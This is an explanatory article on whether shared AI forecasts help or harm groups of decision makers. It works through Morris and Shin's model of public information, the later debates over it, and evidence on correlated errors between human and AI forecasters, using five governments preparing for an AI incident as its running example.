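# Shared AI forecasts: do the gains from coordination outweigh the risks of herding?

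## What is a shared AI forecast, and how can it help or harm a group?

A shared AI forecast is an AI system's assessment of what is likely to happen that many decision makers receive in the same or nearly the same form. Examples include a published probability and the answer a chatbot gives everyone who asks the same question. Sharing a forecast spreads knowledge with little effort and can help people act together, but it also exposes them all to the same mistake. Economists studied this trade-off long before AI forecasters existed, often in central banking and financial markets, and most of their terms apply here unchanged.

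Suppose that five governments must each decide how much to prepare for a serious AI incident in the coming year, such as an attack in which AI agents disable hospitals and power grids in several countries. Preparation runs from 0 (none) to 100 (everything the country could do). Some level in between is right, given the true size of the danger, but nobody knows which. Each government has evidence of its own: incident reports from its companies, tests by its own specialists, intelligence it keeps to itself. All five also have the same AI forecast. The forecast points to a level of 40, and one government's own evidence points to 60. (The figures are invented.)

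### What each government knows, and what it knows about the others

The government's own evidence is a private signal: information that only one decision maker has, with errors of its own. How far should it trust that evidence against the forecast? The answer depends on precision, which is one divided by the variance of a signal's error. Say the forecast typically misses by 10 points and the government's evidence by 20. The variances are then 100 and 400, so the forecast's precision, written α, is 0.01, and the private signal's precision, written β, is 0.0025. The forecast is four times as precise and earns four fifths of the weight:

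(α × 40 + β × 60) / (α + β) = 44

This is the best estimate if the two errors are unrelated and the government has no other information. It also exposes all five governments to a shared mistake. If the forecast is 20 points too low, it lowers each government's estimate by 16 points. The errors in their private evidence differ between countries, so they partly cancel in the average.

If the forecaster now publishes the number and presents it to all five governments at a joint meeting, it becomes a public signal. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), the paper behind much of the later theory, defines a public signal as one whose content is common knowledge. This is a strong condition because each government must know the number, know that the others know it, know that they know that it knows, and so on without end.

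Because the forecast is common knowledge, it also helps each government predict what the others think. The government that has settled on 44 cannot see the other four's evidence, and its best guess is that this evidence centres on 44 too. But it knows that the others also give four fifths of the weight to 40, so it expects their estimates to average 40.8, much closer to the forecast than its own estimate. If it then works out what the others expect one another's estimates to be, it arrives at about 40.2. Morris and Shin prove that every further step of this kind moves closer to the public signal, until private evidence has no influence.

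Suppose instead that nobody publishes a forecast. Analysts in each capital privately ask the same chatbot the same question, and each gets the answer 40. This is a common signal, meaning the same information received by everyone without their knowing that the others have it too. The government still arrives at 44, but it has no reason to think the others saw the same 40, so it expects their estimates to average 44 as well. All five estimates still contain the forecast's error, and none of the governments has learned anything about what the others will do. If they later compare notes, the five matching answers will look like independent findings even though they all came from the same forecast.

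The distinction comes from a laboratory experiment in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020), where 118 students traded an asset that would pay either 10 or nothing. Traders could buy private hints about the payment, each of them right 80% of the time. In some markets everyone also received the same free hint, which was just as accurate. For one group of traders this hint was public, meaning they knew it was identical for all of them. For another group it was common, meaning it was still identical but they knew only that each trader had a hint of that quality. Prices leaned towards the public hint more than its quality justified. With the common hint that distortion disappeared, and prices ended up about as informative as in markets with no free hint.

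However, traders bought fewer private hints whenever they had a free signal, and they cut back more when that signal was common than when it was public. The hints they still bought were enough, taken together, to reveal what the asset would pay. But if five governments all scaled back their own testing, they might not collect enough information between them to find the right answer.

A real chatbot falls between the two cases, though closer to the common signal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors in AI forecasting, treats AI assistance as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source that is always available. That privacy is incomplete because, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out, anyone can often anticipate or even reproduce the output of a widely available system by querying the same tool.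 An official who suspects that colleagues abroad use the same assistant can ask it the same question and see roughly what they would have seen, but still has to guess whether they asked it and whether they believed the answer.

### Forecasts that already reach millions

A clear recent example of a shared AI forecast comes from farming. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted forecasts of the start of the monsoon rains to more than 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). The forecasts combined two AI weather models with 125 years of rainfall records. In follow-up surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. The messages were local, so only farmers in the same area received the same forecast.

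That year the rains arrived early in the south, which led most people to expect an early season, but then stalled for almost three weeks. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* reports that the forecast had predicted this unusual pause. It also quotes Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who had mostly gone by his own experience and local knowledge and now intends to rely on the forecast. He passed it on to his neighbours, which made it a little more public than a text message alone. His remark shows how reliance on a shared source can grow for a good reason, the source's accuracy, though one man's remark is not evidence that farmers have stopped using their own observations.

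The researchers who built the system were concerned with what farmers already knew. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a region where the rains have not started by June 26. Historical dates alone put the chance of their starting in the following week at 9%, but the chance is 42% once the calculation includes the fact that they have not started yet, which any farmer there can observe. Farmers who correctly combine a forecast with their own knowledge benefit whenever it contains something new, while those who take it at face value benefit only if it is better than what they would have used otherwise. At longer ranges, the AI weather models alone did not meet this second condition, and the team sent out a blend that did.

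Google's AI summaries are closer to a common signal. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the Google chief executive's address to the company's developer conference, reports over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and over 900 million for the Gemini app. These figures measure the reach of the services, and certainly far fewer people received any one answer. Each user also reads the summary alone, without seeing who else has read it.

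### When it pays to do what others do

So far we have assumed that each government only wants to get its own level right. Often it will also care what the others do, and it matters whether it wants to match them or differ from them.

Some forms of preparation are strategic complements, meaning that they become more useful as more governments adopt them. Strict safety rules for AI companies are a plausible example. If only one country adopts them, companies can move their riskiest work across the border, but they have fewer places to go if all five countries do. Other forms are strategic substitutes, which become less useful as more governments adopt them. For example, a government gains less from having its own emergency response team if its four neighbours all maintain teams that they would lend.

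Traffic is the standard example of substitutes. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) bases its experiments on a game in which drivers choose between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of drivers on that road. If drivers split evenly, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes, and if nearly all of them pick the same road, the trip takes close to 100. A broadcast forecast of what other drivers will do changes the traffic it describes.

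The coordination weight, r, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a decision maker cares about matching others relative to matching the facts. At r = 0, the government in the example ignores its neighbours and chooses 44. As r rises, its choice moves down towards the forecast, because it expects its neighbours to choose values near there. When choices are substitutes, the government instead has a reason to move away from its neighbours' choices and rely more on evidence they lack.

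The contrast is sharper when people delegate decisions to AI agents, because many agents run on language models with similar training data and design, and sometimes on the same model. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) argues that this similarity may make agents good at tasks where everyone has to choose the same action, but may hold them back on tasks where it is better to choose different ones.

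### What a group can gain and lose

The first gain from a shared forecast is more accurate estimates. A government that relies only on its own evidence is off by 20 points in a typical year. If it also uses the forecast and weights the two correctly, it is off by about 9.

The other is the coordination gain, which a group gets when its members' actions fit together, apart from any benefit of knowing the facts better. If all five governments can see the same warning and know that the others see it, they can raise their alert levels in the same week. In principle, even an uninformative signal can help a group coordinate. Morris and Shin recall an older literature in which a public event with no bearing on the economy coordinates behaviour simply because everyone can see it. A common signal helps much less with coordination, since nobody who receives it knows that the others have it.

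Against these stand three possible losses:

- Overweighting means giving a public signal more weight than its precision justifies as evidence about the facts, here more than four fifths. It needs no foolishness on anyone's part, since a government that wants to match its neighbours has a sound reason to lean on the one number they all have, as Morris and Shin show in a model built on Keynes's comparison of investing to a beauty contest.
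- Crowding out is a fall in the private information that people gather because a shared forecast is available. A finance ministry with a good free forecast on its desk may see little point in paying for a national testing team.
- Private knowledge may also exist and never show in what people do. The five governments' own evidence, if they could pool it, would be slightly more precise than the forecast (5 × 0.0025 = 0.0125, against 0.01), but when all of them choose levels near 40, nobody watching can work out what that evidence was.

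### Why agreement is not always herding

Herding means that people act alike because they follow a shared source or each other, and so don't use their private information. In the classic models, which Morris and Shin trace to 1992 work by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani and co-authors, people learn from what others do. If two governments have raised their alert levels, a third may follow them against its own evidence. A fourth then sees three governments in agreement but learns nothing from the third's decision.

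But people also act alike because the evidence is good. Five governments that each give a precise forecast four fifths of the weight will rightly choose similar levels of preparation, so similarity alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A better test is how a government would respond if it found evidence that contradicted the forecast. It is herding if it would prepare the same amount regardless. If it would adjust its preparation by as much as the finding deserves, it is still using its own evidence, however closely its choice resembles the others'.

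It can be very hard to tell from outside whether forecasters agree independently or because they share the same errors, and the difference matters a great deal for how much to trust a consensus. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers a panel of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about 5 times in 100 million. The paper then simulates correlated errors, which are mistakes that several forecasters make on the same questions and in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying scores that decide whether each adviser is right, all 14 are wrong together about 1.5% of the time.

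The same model also gives the odds that a unanimous panel is mistaken, which a government would want to know. On yes-or-no questions, 14 independent advisers are wrong in about one in 140,000 of their unanimous verdicts. The correlated panel, which splits on about 63% of questions, is wrong in at least one in 25.

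## When can a more accurate public forecast leave everyone worse off?

A public forecast can make a group's decisions worse even when it is informative and everyone who uses it is rational. Morris and Shin proved this in 2002 with a model in which people want to be right and also want to match one another. Economists have since debated how often this would happen. In the original model, only a very inaccurate forecast does harm. But an accurate forecast can still help a group less than a noisier one if it repeats mistakes its users already make.

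### What each government wants

The model has so many players that no single one can shift the average, but we can use the five governments from the last section to illustrate it. Each chooses a level of preparation, a. The right level is θ (theta), which nobody knows. Each government's only information about θ is the public forecast, y, and its own private evidence, x. Both equal θ plus a random error, and the errors are unrelated to one another.

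A government's payoff has two parts:

payoff = −(1 − r) × (a − θ)² − r × (L − average L)

The first part penalizes a government for missing the right level. In the second, L is the average squared distance between the government's choice and everyone's choices, and "average L" is the mean of L across the whole group. A government therefore does well on this part if its L is below average, meaning its choice is closer to everyone's choices than is typical for the group. The coordination weight, r, sets how much this part matters.

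Because the payoff compares each government with the average, matching is a zero-sum contest, and what one government gains the others lose. Investors are in this position when they profit by guessing the crowd's next move better than their rivals. Ministers might be too, if the press ranks them against each other and one looks steady only because another looks out of step. When we add up everyone's payoffs, the contest cancels out. Welfare then depends only on how far the choices are from θ. (Governments may also gain jointly from matching, which the next section takes up.)

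### Why rational governments lean on the forecast

In a large group, a government can treat the average L as fixed. Its best choice is then a weighted average of two guesses:

a = (1 − r) × E[θ] + r × E[average action]

Here E[ ] means the government's best guess, given x and y. The difficulty is that the average action depends on what the others guess, and they face the same problem. To solve it, suppose that every other government puts some weight k on its own evidence and the rest, 1 − k, on the forecast. We can then work out which k is consistent with everyone choosing well:

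1. The private errors cancel out across a large group, so the average action is kθ + (1 − k)y.
2. The government doesn't know θ, so its best guess of the average action is k × E[θ] + (1 − k)y.
3. Putting this into the best choice gives a = (1 − r + rk) × E[θ] + r(1 − k)y.
4. Its best guess of θ is the precision-weighted average (αy + βx) / (α + β). The weight on x in its choice is therefore (1 − r + rk) × β / (α + β).
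5. If everyone follows the same rule, this weight must itself equal k. Solving for k gives (1 − r)β / [α + (1 − r)β].

The equilibrium action, from which no government wants to depart, is therefore

a = [αy + (1 − r)βx] / [α + (1 − r)β]

This is the ordinary precision-weighted average, except that private evidence is weighted as if its precision were multiplied by (1 − r). If the forecast is 40 and a government's own evidence points to 60, the government chooses 44 when it cares only about the facts, 42.2 when r is 1/2 and 41.2 when r is 3/4.

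A second way to reach the same answer better explains where the extra weight comes from. The government's choice depends on its guess about θ, its guess about the others' guesses, its guess about their guesses about one another, and so on. In the last section these guesses were 44, 40.8 and about 40.2. With r at 1/2, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the weighted sum is again 42.2. The more weight a government puts on the later guesses, the closer its choice is to the forecast.

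Morris and Shin trace this overweighting to the failure of a familiar rule of probability. A government whose estimate is 44 must also expect its estimate to be 44 after it sees more evidence, since otherwise it should change its estimate now. But it expects the others' estimates to average 40.8. If it expected them to average 44, every later guess would also be 44, and the overweighting would disappear. It arises because each government knows something that the others don't.

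Governments may differ in how much they care about matching each other. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) extends the model to players with ties of different strengths. A player with strong ties responds more to the public signal. So does a player whose neighbours have strong ties to others, because those neighbours will stay close to the signal. A government with only a moderate wish to match others could rely heavily on a forecast because its allies do.

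A forecast can also have this pull without being fully public. In Morris and Shin's *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (2002), players receive private signals with correlated errors. They weight each signal by its precision multiplied by (1 − r) / (1 − rρ), where ρ (rho) is the correlation. At r = 3/4, a signal with uncorrelated errors counts for a quarter of its precision, while one with a correlation of 0.9 counts for 77% of it. If each government privately asks its own chatbot and knows that the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, it has reason to treat the answer almost like a published number.

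### How more accuracy can do harm

To find the effect on welfare, we take the equilibrium action, subtract θ, square the result and average it. The forecast's error has variance 1/α and the private error has variance 1/β, so this gives

welfare = −[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

Welfare reaches its maximum, zero, when every government is exactly right. In the table, r is 3/4, β is 1, and the forecast's accuracy rises from zero.

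| Forecast's precision (α) | Weight it receives | Weight it deserves | Welfare | Welfare if it received the weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forecast) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/9 | −1.33 | −0.89 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 | −0.68 | −0.50 |

When α = 1/8, the forecast's error variance is 8, compared with 1 for each government's own evidence. A weight of 1/9 on the forecast would minimize the average squared miss, but the governments give it 1/3. The forecast's error then adds (1/3)² × 8 = 0.89 to the average squared miss, and the private error adds (2/3)² × 1 = 0.44. The total is 1.33, worse than the 1 they would get without the forecast.

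Everyone would be better off if all the governments agreed to ignore the forecast. But no government would want to keep the agreement, because the forecast still contains some information about the facts. Once other governments start using it, it also helps predict what they will do.

Once α passes 1/8, further improvements to the forecast help. At α = 1/2, the forecast does as well as no forecast, and at α = 1 it does clearly better. The last column isolates the effect of overweighting by showing what would happen if governments gave the forecast only the weight its accuracy justifies. In that case, even a poor forecast would help a little.

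A more accurate forecast can lower welfare only if governments also have private evidence. If they know only the forecast, they all choose y, welfare is −1/α, and every improvement in the forecast helps. Better private evidence always raises welfare, but the forecast must then be more precise to help. Morris and Shin drew from this the rule of thumb that when people are already very well informed, official bodies should publish more information only if it is very precise.

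### How bad does the forecast have to be?

The result attracted a lot of attention as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, kept the model exactly as it was and asked which values of α and β produce the harm. A small improvement in the forecast lowers welfare only if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is positive only when r is above 1/2, so a more accurate forecast can leave everyone worse off only if governments care more about matching each other than about the facts. Its maximum is 1/8, at r = 3/4, so the forecast's error variance must also be more than eight times that of a single government's own evidence. At r = 5/8 or 7/8, it must be more than ten times as large.

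Svensson also compared publishing the forecast with publishing nothing. Publishing nothing is better only if α is below β(2r − 1). Since r is less than 1, this threshold is always below β, so a forecast at least as precise as each government's own evidence is always better than no forecast.

For the five governments, these thresholds are easy to meet. Their own evidence typically misses by 20 points. With r at 3/4, publishing the forecast is better than silence if the forecast typically misses by less than about 28 points. A small improvement would do harm only if the forecast typically missed by more than 57, and even a forecast of 50 every time could never miss by more than 50. The forecast in the example typically misses by 10. Each government is then typically off by 9.5 points, compared with 8.9 if it weighted the forecast correctly, so overweighting loses about half a point out of a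 gain of eleven.

The conditions are also strict when the question has a yes-or-no answer. In Morris and Shin's version of this case, each signal points to one of the two answers, and a more accurate public signal can do harm only if private signals are right more than 97% of the time. If they are right 98% of the time and r is 3/4, improving the public signal does harm until it is right about 78% of the time, and helps after that.

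Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank's forecast could be so much noisier than private ones, since central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any single firm. He also doubted that having no public information was a real option. Some always exists, and there may already be enough of it that further accuracy no longer hurts the group.

AI forecasts probably pass the same test on many questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot, but forecasts this close to professional standard are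 unlikely to be eight times as noisy as a ministry's own analysis.

However, a tournament score is little help in judging evidence that only one government holds. A government with a source inside an AI company might know far more about a particular danger than any forecaster working from public material. On that question, β could be very high relative to α, and the original warning would then apply.

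In their *Reply*, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that the precision a forecast needs can still be quite high when people care a great deal about matching. At r = 0.95, a forecast must be at least 90% as precise as private evidence to be better than no forecast. Whether a given forecast is precise enough is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on the setting.

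### When only the total matters

Svensson's thresholds assume that each government's miss counts separately. Morris and Shin also considered a case where only the average action has to be right. Suppose the five governments pay into a joint fund for emergency response. If one pays too much and another too little, the fund may still be the right size.

This makes private evidence more valuable, because its errors partly cancel in the average and the forecast's error doesn't. If each government uses only its own evidence, the average typically misses by 8.9 points. Giving the forecast a weight of 44%, which is now the best possible, reduces the typical miss to 6.7 points. But governments that care only about their own accuracy give the forecast a weight of 80%, and the average then typically misses by 8.2 points.

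If the governments also want to match each other and r is 3/4, they give the forecast 94% of the weight, and the average misses by 9.4. That is worse than having no forecast, even though the forecast is four times as precise as any one government's evidence. With these numbers, publishing the forecast makes the average less accurate whenever r is above 1/2.

In the original model, a good forecast can do harm if we judge the group by its total payoff. This result depends heavily on the errors in private evidence being unrelated, and Morris and Shin call the example rather simplistic for this reason. Private evidence often comes from common sources. Five ministries that read the same incident reports will share some errors, and these won't cancel out.

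### A forecast that repeats its users' mistake

Shared errors are central to the reply by Morris, Shin and Tong. They were concerned with a conventional wisdom that is widely held and wrong. Imagine that an influential report understates how quickly AI agents are improving, and that analysts in every capital have read it. Their example has two players, who here are two governments with r = 1/2. Each government's evidence is

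x = θ + z/2 + ε/2

where z is the mistake in the report and ε is an error that only this government makes. Both have a variance of 1, so the evidence has an error variance of 1/2, and half of that comes from the report.

The forecaster can draw on two sources. The first is θ + ωz, where z is the report's mistake and ω (omega) sets how strongly it affects the source. The second has its own error, also with variance 1, which is independent of the report. The forecaster can publish either the best combination of the two or the independent source alone.

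At ω = 1, the best combination is the simple average of the two sources. Its error variance is 1/2, while that of the independent source alone is 1. Anyone who judged the two forecasts by their accuracy would publish the combination. But the governments do better with the other one:

| What the forecaster publishes | Forecast's error variance | Welfare | Welfare with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
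| Nothing | – | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The combination | 0.5 | −0.389 | −0.375 |
| The independent source alone | 1 | −0.347 | −0.333 |

With the combined forecast, each government puts a third of the weight on its own evidence and two thirds on the forecast. Both contain the report's mistake, z/2, so all of it remains whatever weights the government chooses, and it contributes 0.25 of the 0.389. The other errors are spread over two sources and together contribute 0.139. With the independent forecast, each government puts 4/7 of the weight on its own evidence, so only 4/7 of the report's mistake remains. Its contribution falls to about 0.08, which more than makes up for the noisier forecast.

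The last column shows that overweighting is a minor part of the problem. If the governments used ideal weights, welfare would improve by only about 0.014 in either case, and the independent forecast would still be better. A government would choose those same weights if it didn't care about matching anyone. Teaching officials not to overreact to a public forecast would do little here, since most of the loss comes from what the forecast contains.

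The example gives a reason to be careful about which forecast to publish, but no reason to publish none. Both forecasts are better than no forecast for every value of ω. Welfare never falls below about −0.42 with the combined forecast, compared with −0.5 when no forecast is published.

The ranking also depends on ω. In a footnote, Svensson proposed 1/2 as the sensible value, which is what the forecaster would get by averaging many private assessments. The forecast then contains everything the governments know, without the errors that each makes alone. The governments are right to ignore their own evidence, and welfare rises to −0.2, far better than with the independent source. The combined forecast is the worse choice only if ω is above about 0.81, which means that the forecaster's source contains the shared mistake at least 1.6 times as strongly as the governments' own evidence does.

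### Does an AI forecast fit this example?

A language model learns largely from text that people have written, including many of the reports and news articles that officials read. If it can search the web, it may also find the same articles they do. It is therefore likely to share some of their mistakes, and it may even repeat their forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that human predictions can appear in a model's training data or search results, so the model can copy the odds from a prediction market. Officials who already follow that market might then mistake the copied odds for an independent forecast.

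Morris, Shin and Tong describe a similar loop for central banks. A central bank watches markets for signs of where the economy is heading, but the more it shapes what markets believe, the more it will "see merely its own reflection." The same could happen to an AI forecaster if officials base their reports on its forecasts and later models learn from those reports.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines overlap (λ) as the share of an AI's evidence that its user already has. Suppose that officials have read 60% of the material an AI can reach. If the AI takes in a random selection of that material, about 60% of the selection will be familiar to them. A better model takes in more of the material, but the overlap stays roughly the same unless the AI gains access to new kinds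 of sources or its users change what they read.

In their model, a rational user who makes decisions alone and knows about the overlap is never worse off for seeing the AI's answer. A user who treats the answer as independent counts the shared evidence twice, and a weak AI then does harm if the overlap, λ, is above 1/2. For a user with no other information, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds β(2λ − 1). Svensson found the same threshold for public forecasts, with the coordination weight in place of the overlap. The same harm can therefore arise because people want to match each other or because they don't realise they have already seen some of the AI's evidence.

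Researchers have so far measured overlaps much lower than 1/2. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an AI's help. They estimated an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. However, these are exam questions, and the workers were right only 61% of the time on their own. A specialist who has spent years reading the literature on AI incidents probably shares far more with a model trained on it. Both models are also old, which matters because the difference between their estimates suggests that overlap doesn't stay entirely constant as models improve.

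AI forecasts also contain some information that well-informed people lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, compares its predictions with prediction-market prices. The market was more accurate than the AI on the harder of two sets of questions, but the best blend of their forecasts gave the AI about a third of the weight and was more accurate than the market alone. The blend could not have improved on the market if the AI had only repeated the traders' view.

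*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on shared errors. It compares the errors of people with those of GPT-5 models. When both predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, their errors had a correlation of 0.22. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96. The second figure is hard to trust because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.51, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Yes-or-no questions also create correlation by themselves. If two people give unrelated answers near 50%, both will be too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't.

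A correlation alone also can't show which forecast a group should want. In the example from Morris, Shin and Tong, the errors of the combined forecast and of a government's own evidence have a correlation of 0.5 when ω is 1, and the independent source is the better choice. When ω is 1/2, the correlation is higher, at 0.63, but the combined forecast is much better. The choice depends on whether the AI's sources contain the shared mistake more strongly than its users' own evidence does, and on what else the forecaster could publish. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* notes that research on AI forecasting has concentrated on accuracy, which measures neither of these.

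One result from Byun and Wilder does closely resemble the example. They tried several ways of prompting the models to contribute something that people had missed. On the social science experiments, asking for contrarian reasoning changed the correlation between the AI's errors and human errors from 0.22 to −0.34. It also raised the average squared error of the AI's own predictions from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But combining these predictions with the human forecasts reduced error by about 6% relative to the human forecasts alone, compared with about 3% for the AI's ordinary predictions. The gains are small, and this was the only combination of prompt and task in which the correlation turned negative.

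## When is acting together worth more than independent judgement?

Acting together is worth more when mismatched choices harm the group as a whole. In the last section they did not, because matching was a zero-sum contest. When mismatches do harm the group, the same forecast that was harmful in that contest becomes useful, and governments may even rely on it too little. Some joint actions also fail unless enough governments take part. In those cases, a forecast matters largely because it shapes what each government expects the others to do.

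### When matching benefits everyone

Woodford (2005), in *Central Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness*, changed one part of Morris and Shin's model. He removed "average L", the term that compared each government with the rest of the group. A government now simply loses more the further its choice is from everyone else's. Behaviour doesn't change, since no single government could affect that average anyway, so the weights from the last section still apply. But the losses from mismatching no longer cancel out when we add up the payoffs:

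welfare = −(1 − r) × (mean squared miss) − r × (mean squared distance between two governments' choices)

Two governments that see the same forecast choose differently only because their private errors differ. If each puts weight k on its own evidence, the mean squared distance between their choices is 2k²/β. The table again uses r = 3/4 and β = 1.

| Forecast's precision (α) | Weight it receives | Mean squared miss | Mean squared distance | Welfare | Weight that would be best for the group |
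|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forecast) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.89 | −1.00 | 7/15 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.22 | −0.42 | 7/9 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 0.68 | 0.08 | −0.23 | 7/8 |

At α = 1/8, the forecast still makes governments less accurate, so it lowers welfare from −1 to −1.33 in the zero-sum version. Here it raises welfare from −1.75 to −1, because it more than halves the mean squared distance between governments, which counts three times as much as accuracy in welfare.

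Woodford proves that a more precise forecast always helps in his version of the model, whatever the values of r and β. In the original model, a more precise forecast could do harm only when r was above 1/2, which means governments cared a lot about matching each other. But if matching has real value, governments that care that much about it also benefit greatly from coordinating.

At α = 1/8, governments already give the forecast more weight than it merits as evidence, yet the last column shows that the group would do better if they raised that weight from 1/3 to 7/15. When one government moves closer to the others, they also benefit from being closer to it, but it ignores their benefit when it makes its choice.

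Whether matching other people's actions has real value depends on the setting and can't be worked out from the algebra. Woodford argued that whatever makes people avoid acting differently from others may well make disagreement harmful to society too, and he called Morris and Shin's extra term "completely unmotivated". But their term does suit investors who compete to guess the crowd's next move. Woodford also doubted that bond traders want to match each other at all. A trader who thinks others have pushed a bond's price too high has a reason to sell it.

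### How much coordination would the group choose?

In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) turned this dispute into a general test by comparing how much people seek to coordinate with how much coordination would be best for the group.

To find the second, imagine that the governments meet before any evidence arrives. They agree on a rule for how each will use its evidence, but they won't be able to share that evidence later. The best rule is the one they would follow if they had a particular coordination weight, which we can call r*. It depends on two costs. Volatility is error in the group's average choice, which comes from the forecast's error. Dispersion is the spread of individual choices around that average, which comes from private errors. Relying more on the forecast reduces dispersion but increases volatility, so

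r* = 1 − (cost of volatility / cost of dispersion)

In the zero-sum model, a unit of volatility reduces welfare as much as a unit of dispersion, so r* is 0. In Woodford's version with r = 0.75, a unit of volatility reduces welfare by 0.25 and a unit of dispersion by 1.75, so r* is about 0.86.

Suppose that the group would act in the best possible way if everyone knew the facts. The results for complements are then:

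- If r* is at least as high as r, a more precise public forecast always helps.
- If r* is lower than r, a more precise public forecast can do harm, as it did in the last section.
- If r* is higher than r, better private evidence can do harm, because it draws people apart.

When r* and r are equal, people already use information as the group would want, and more information helps, whether public or private. Angeletos and Pavan's 2006 draft of the same title gives an example only slightly different from Woodford's. If each government wants to be close to the group's average choice, rather than to each of the other governments' choices, it seeks exactly as much coordination as is best for the group.

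Firms often coordinate too little when they invest. In one example, a firm's return depends on underlying productivity and on how much other firms invest, with a weight of *a* on the others' investment. Each firm gives weight *a* to matching the others' investment, but 2*a* would be best, because each ignores how its investment raises the others' returns. Firms also invest too little overall. If *a* is 1/4, the best level of investment is 50% higher than the level they choose even when they know the underlying productivity. A more precise public forecast always helps in this example, although it can make total investment more volatile.

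Hellwig (2005), in *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures*, studied another case, in which firms must set prices before they know how much money is in circulation. Each firm has private evidence about the amount, and all of them see a public signal. If firms guess differently, their prices differ for no good reason, and the economy makes too much of some goods and too little of others. A firm that relies on its own evidence also makes demand harder for other firms to predict, but it doesn't take this effect into account when setting its price.

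Better public information always raises welfare in Hellwig's model, but better private information can lower it. Suppose that a 1% price cut raises a firm's sales by 6%, and r is 3/4. Firms then treat their private information as if it were a quarter as precise as it is, but welfare would be highest if they treated it as 1/24 as precise. If firms start with no private information, improving it lowers welfare until it is about 2.7 times as precise as all their public information. Welfare returns to its starting level only when private information is 16 times as precise as public information. In Morris and Shin's model, better private information always raises welfare.

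| Setting | Coordination sought | Coordination best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Contest to guess the crowd (Morris and Shin) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Staying close to the group's average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Staying close to each of the others (Woodford) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Investment that raises others' returns, a = 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Setting prices (Hellwig) | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The desire to match others comes from a market imperfection in the first and last of these settings, so we can't tell from its origin whether it is excessive. Angeletos and Pavan also noted that nobody had yet derived Keynes's beauty contest from a full model of a financial market. The case for harm therefore depended on a payoff that Morris and Shin had assumed, while Hellwig derived his from how firms and households behave.

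To help place the five governments in the table, we can ask whether the group would gain if their levels of preparation moved closer together without becoming more accurate on average. It probably would in the case of strict safety rules for AI companies, since companies would have less reason to relocate, but probably not if ministers merely want to avoid standing out in the press.

The test has two limits. First, people may act badly even when they know the facts, and better information can then make things worse. Suppose an investment earns a firm a return of θ per unit, but 70% of this comes at other people's expense. With the costs in Angeletos and Pavan's example, the firm invests an amount equal to m, its best estimate of θ. Society then gains 0.3m² on average, but the investment costs m²/2, so the net result is a loss of 0.2m². A better forecast, public or private, increases this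 loss because it lets firms pursue such returns more effectively. A better forecast would help if less than half of the return came at others' expense.

Second, the result depends on whose gains are counted. In Angeletos and Pavan's analysis, better public information raises industry profits when firms compete on price, but that calculation leaves out the effect on customers.

### When an action works only if enough others join

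These results apply to groups with only one equilibrium, but many joint actions have at least two. Suppose many governments are considering a joint scheme to inspect AI companies, and it works only if a large enough share of the governments join. Joining costs 0.4, and each member receives 1 if the scheme works. Members therefore gain 0.6 if it works and lose 0.4 if it fails. Governments that stay out get 0 either way.

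If everyone knows that the scheme needs 70% of governments to join, each government wants to do what it expects the others to do. Everyone joining and everyone staying out are therefore both stable outcomes, and the facts alone don't determine which will happen.

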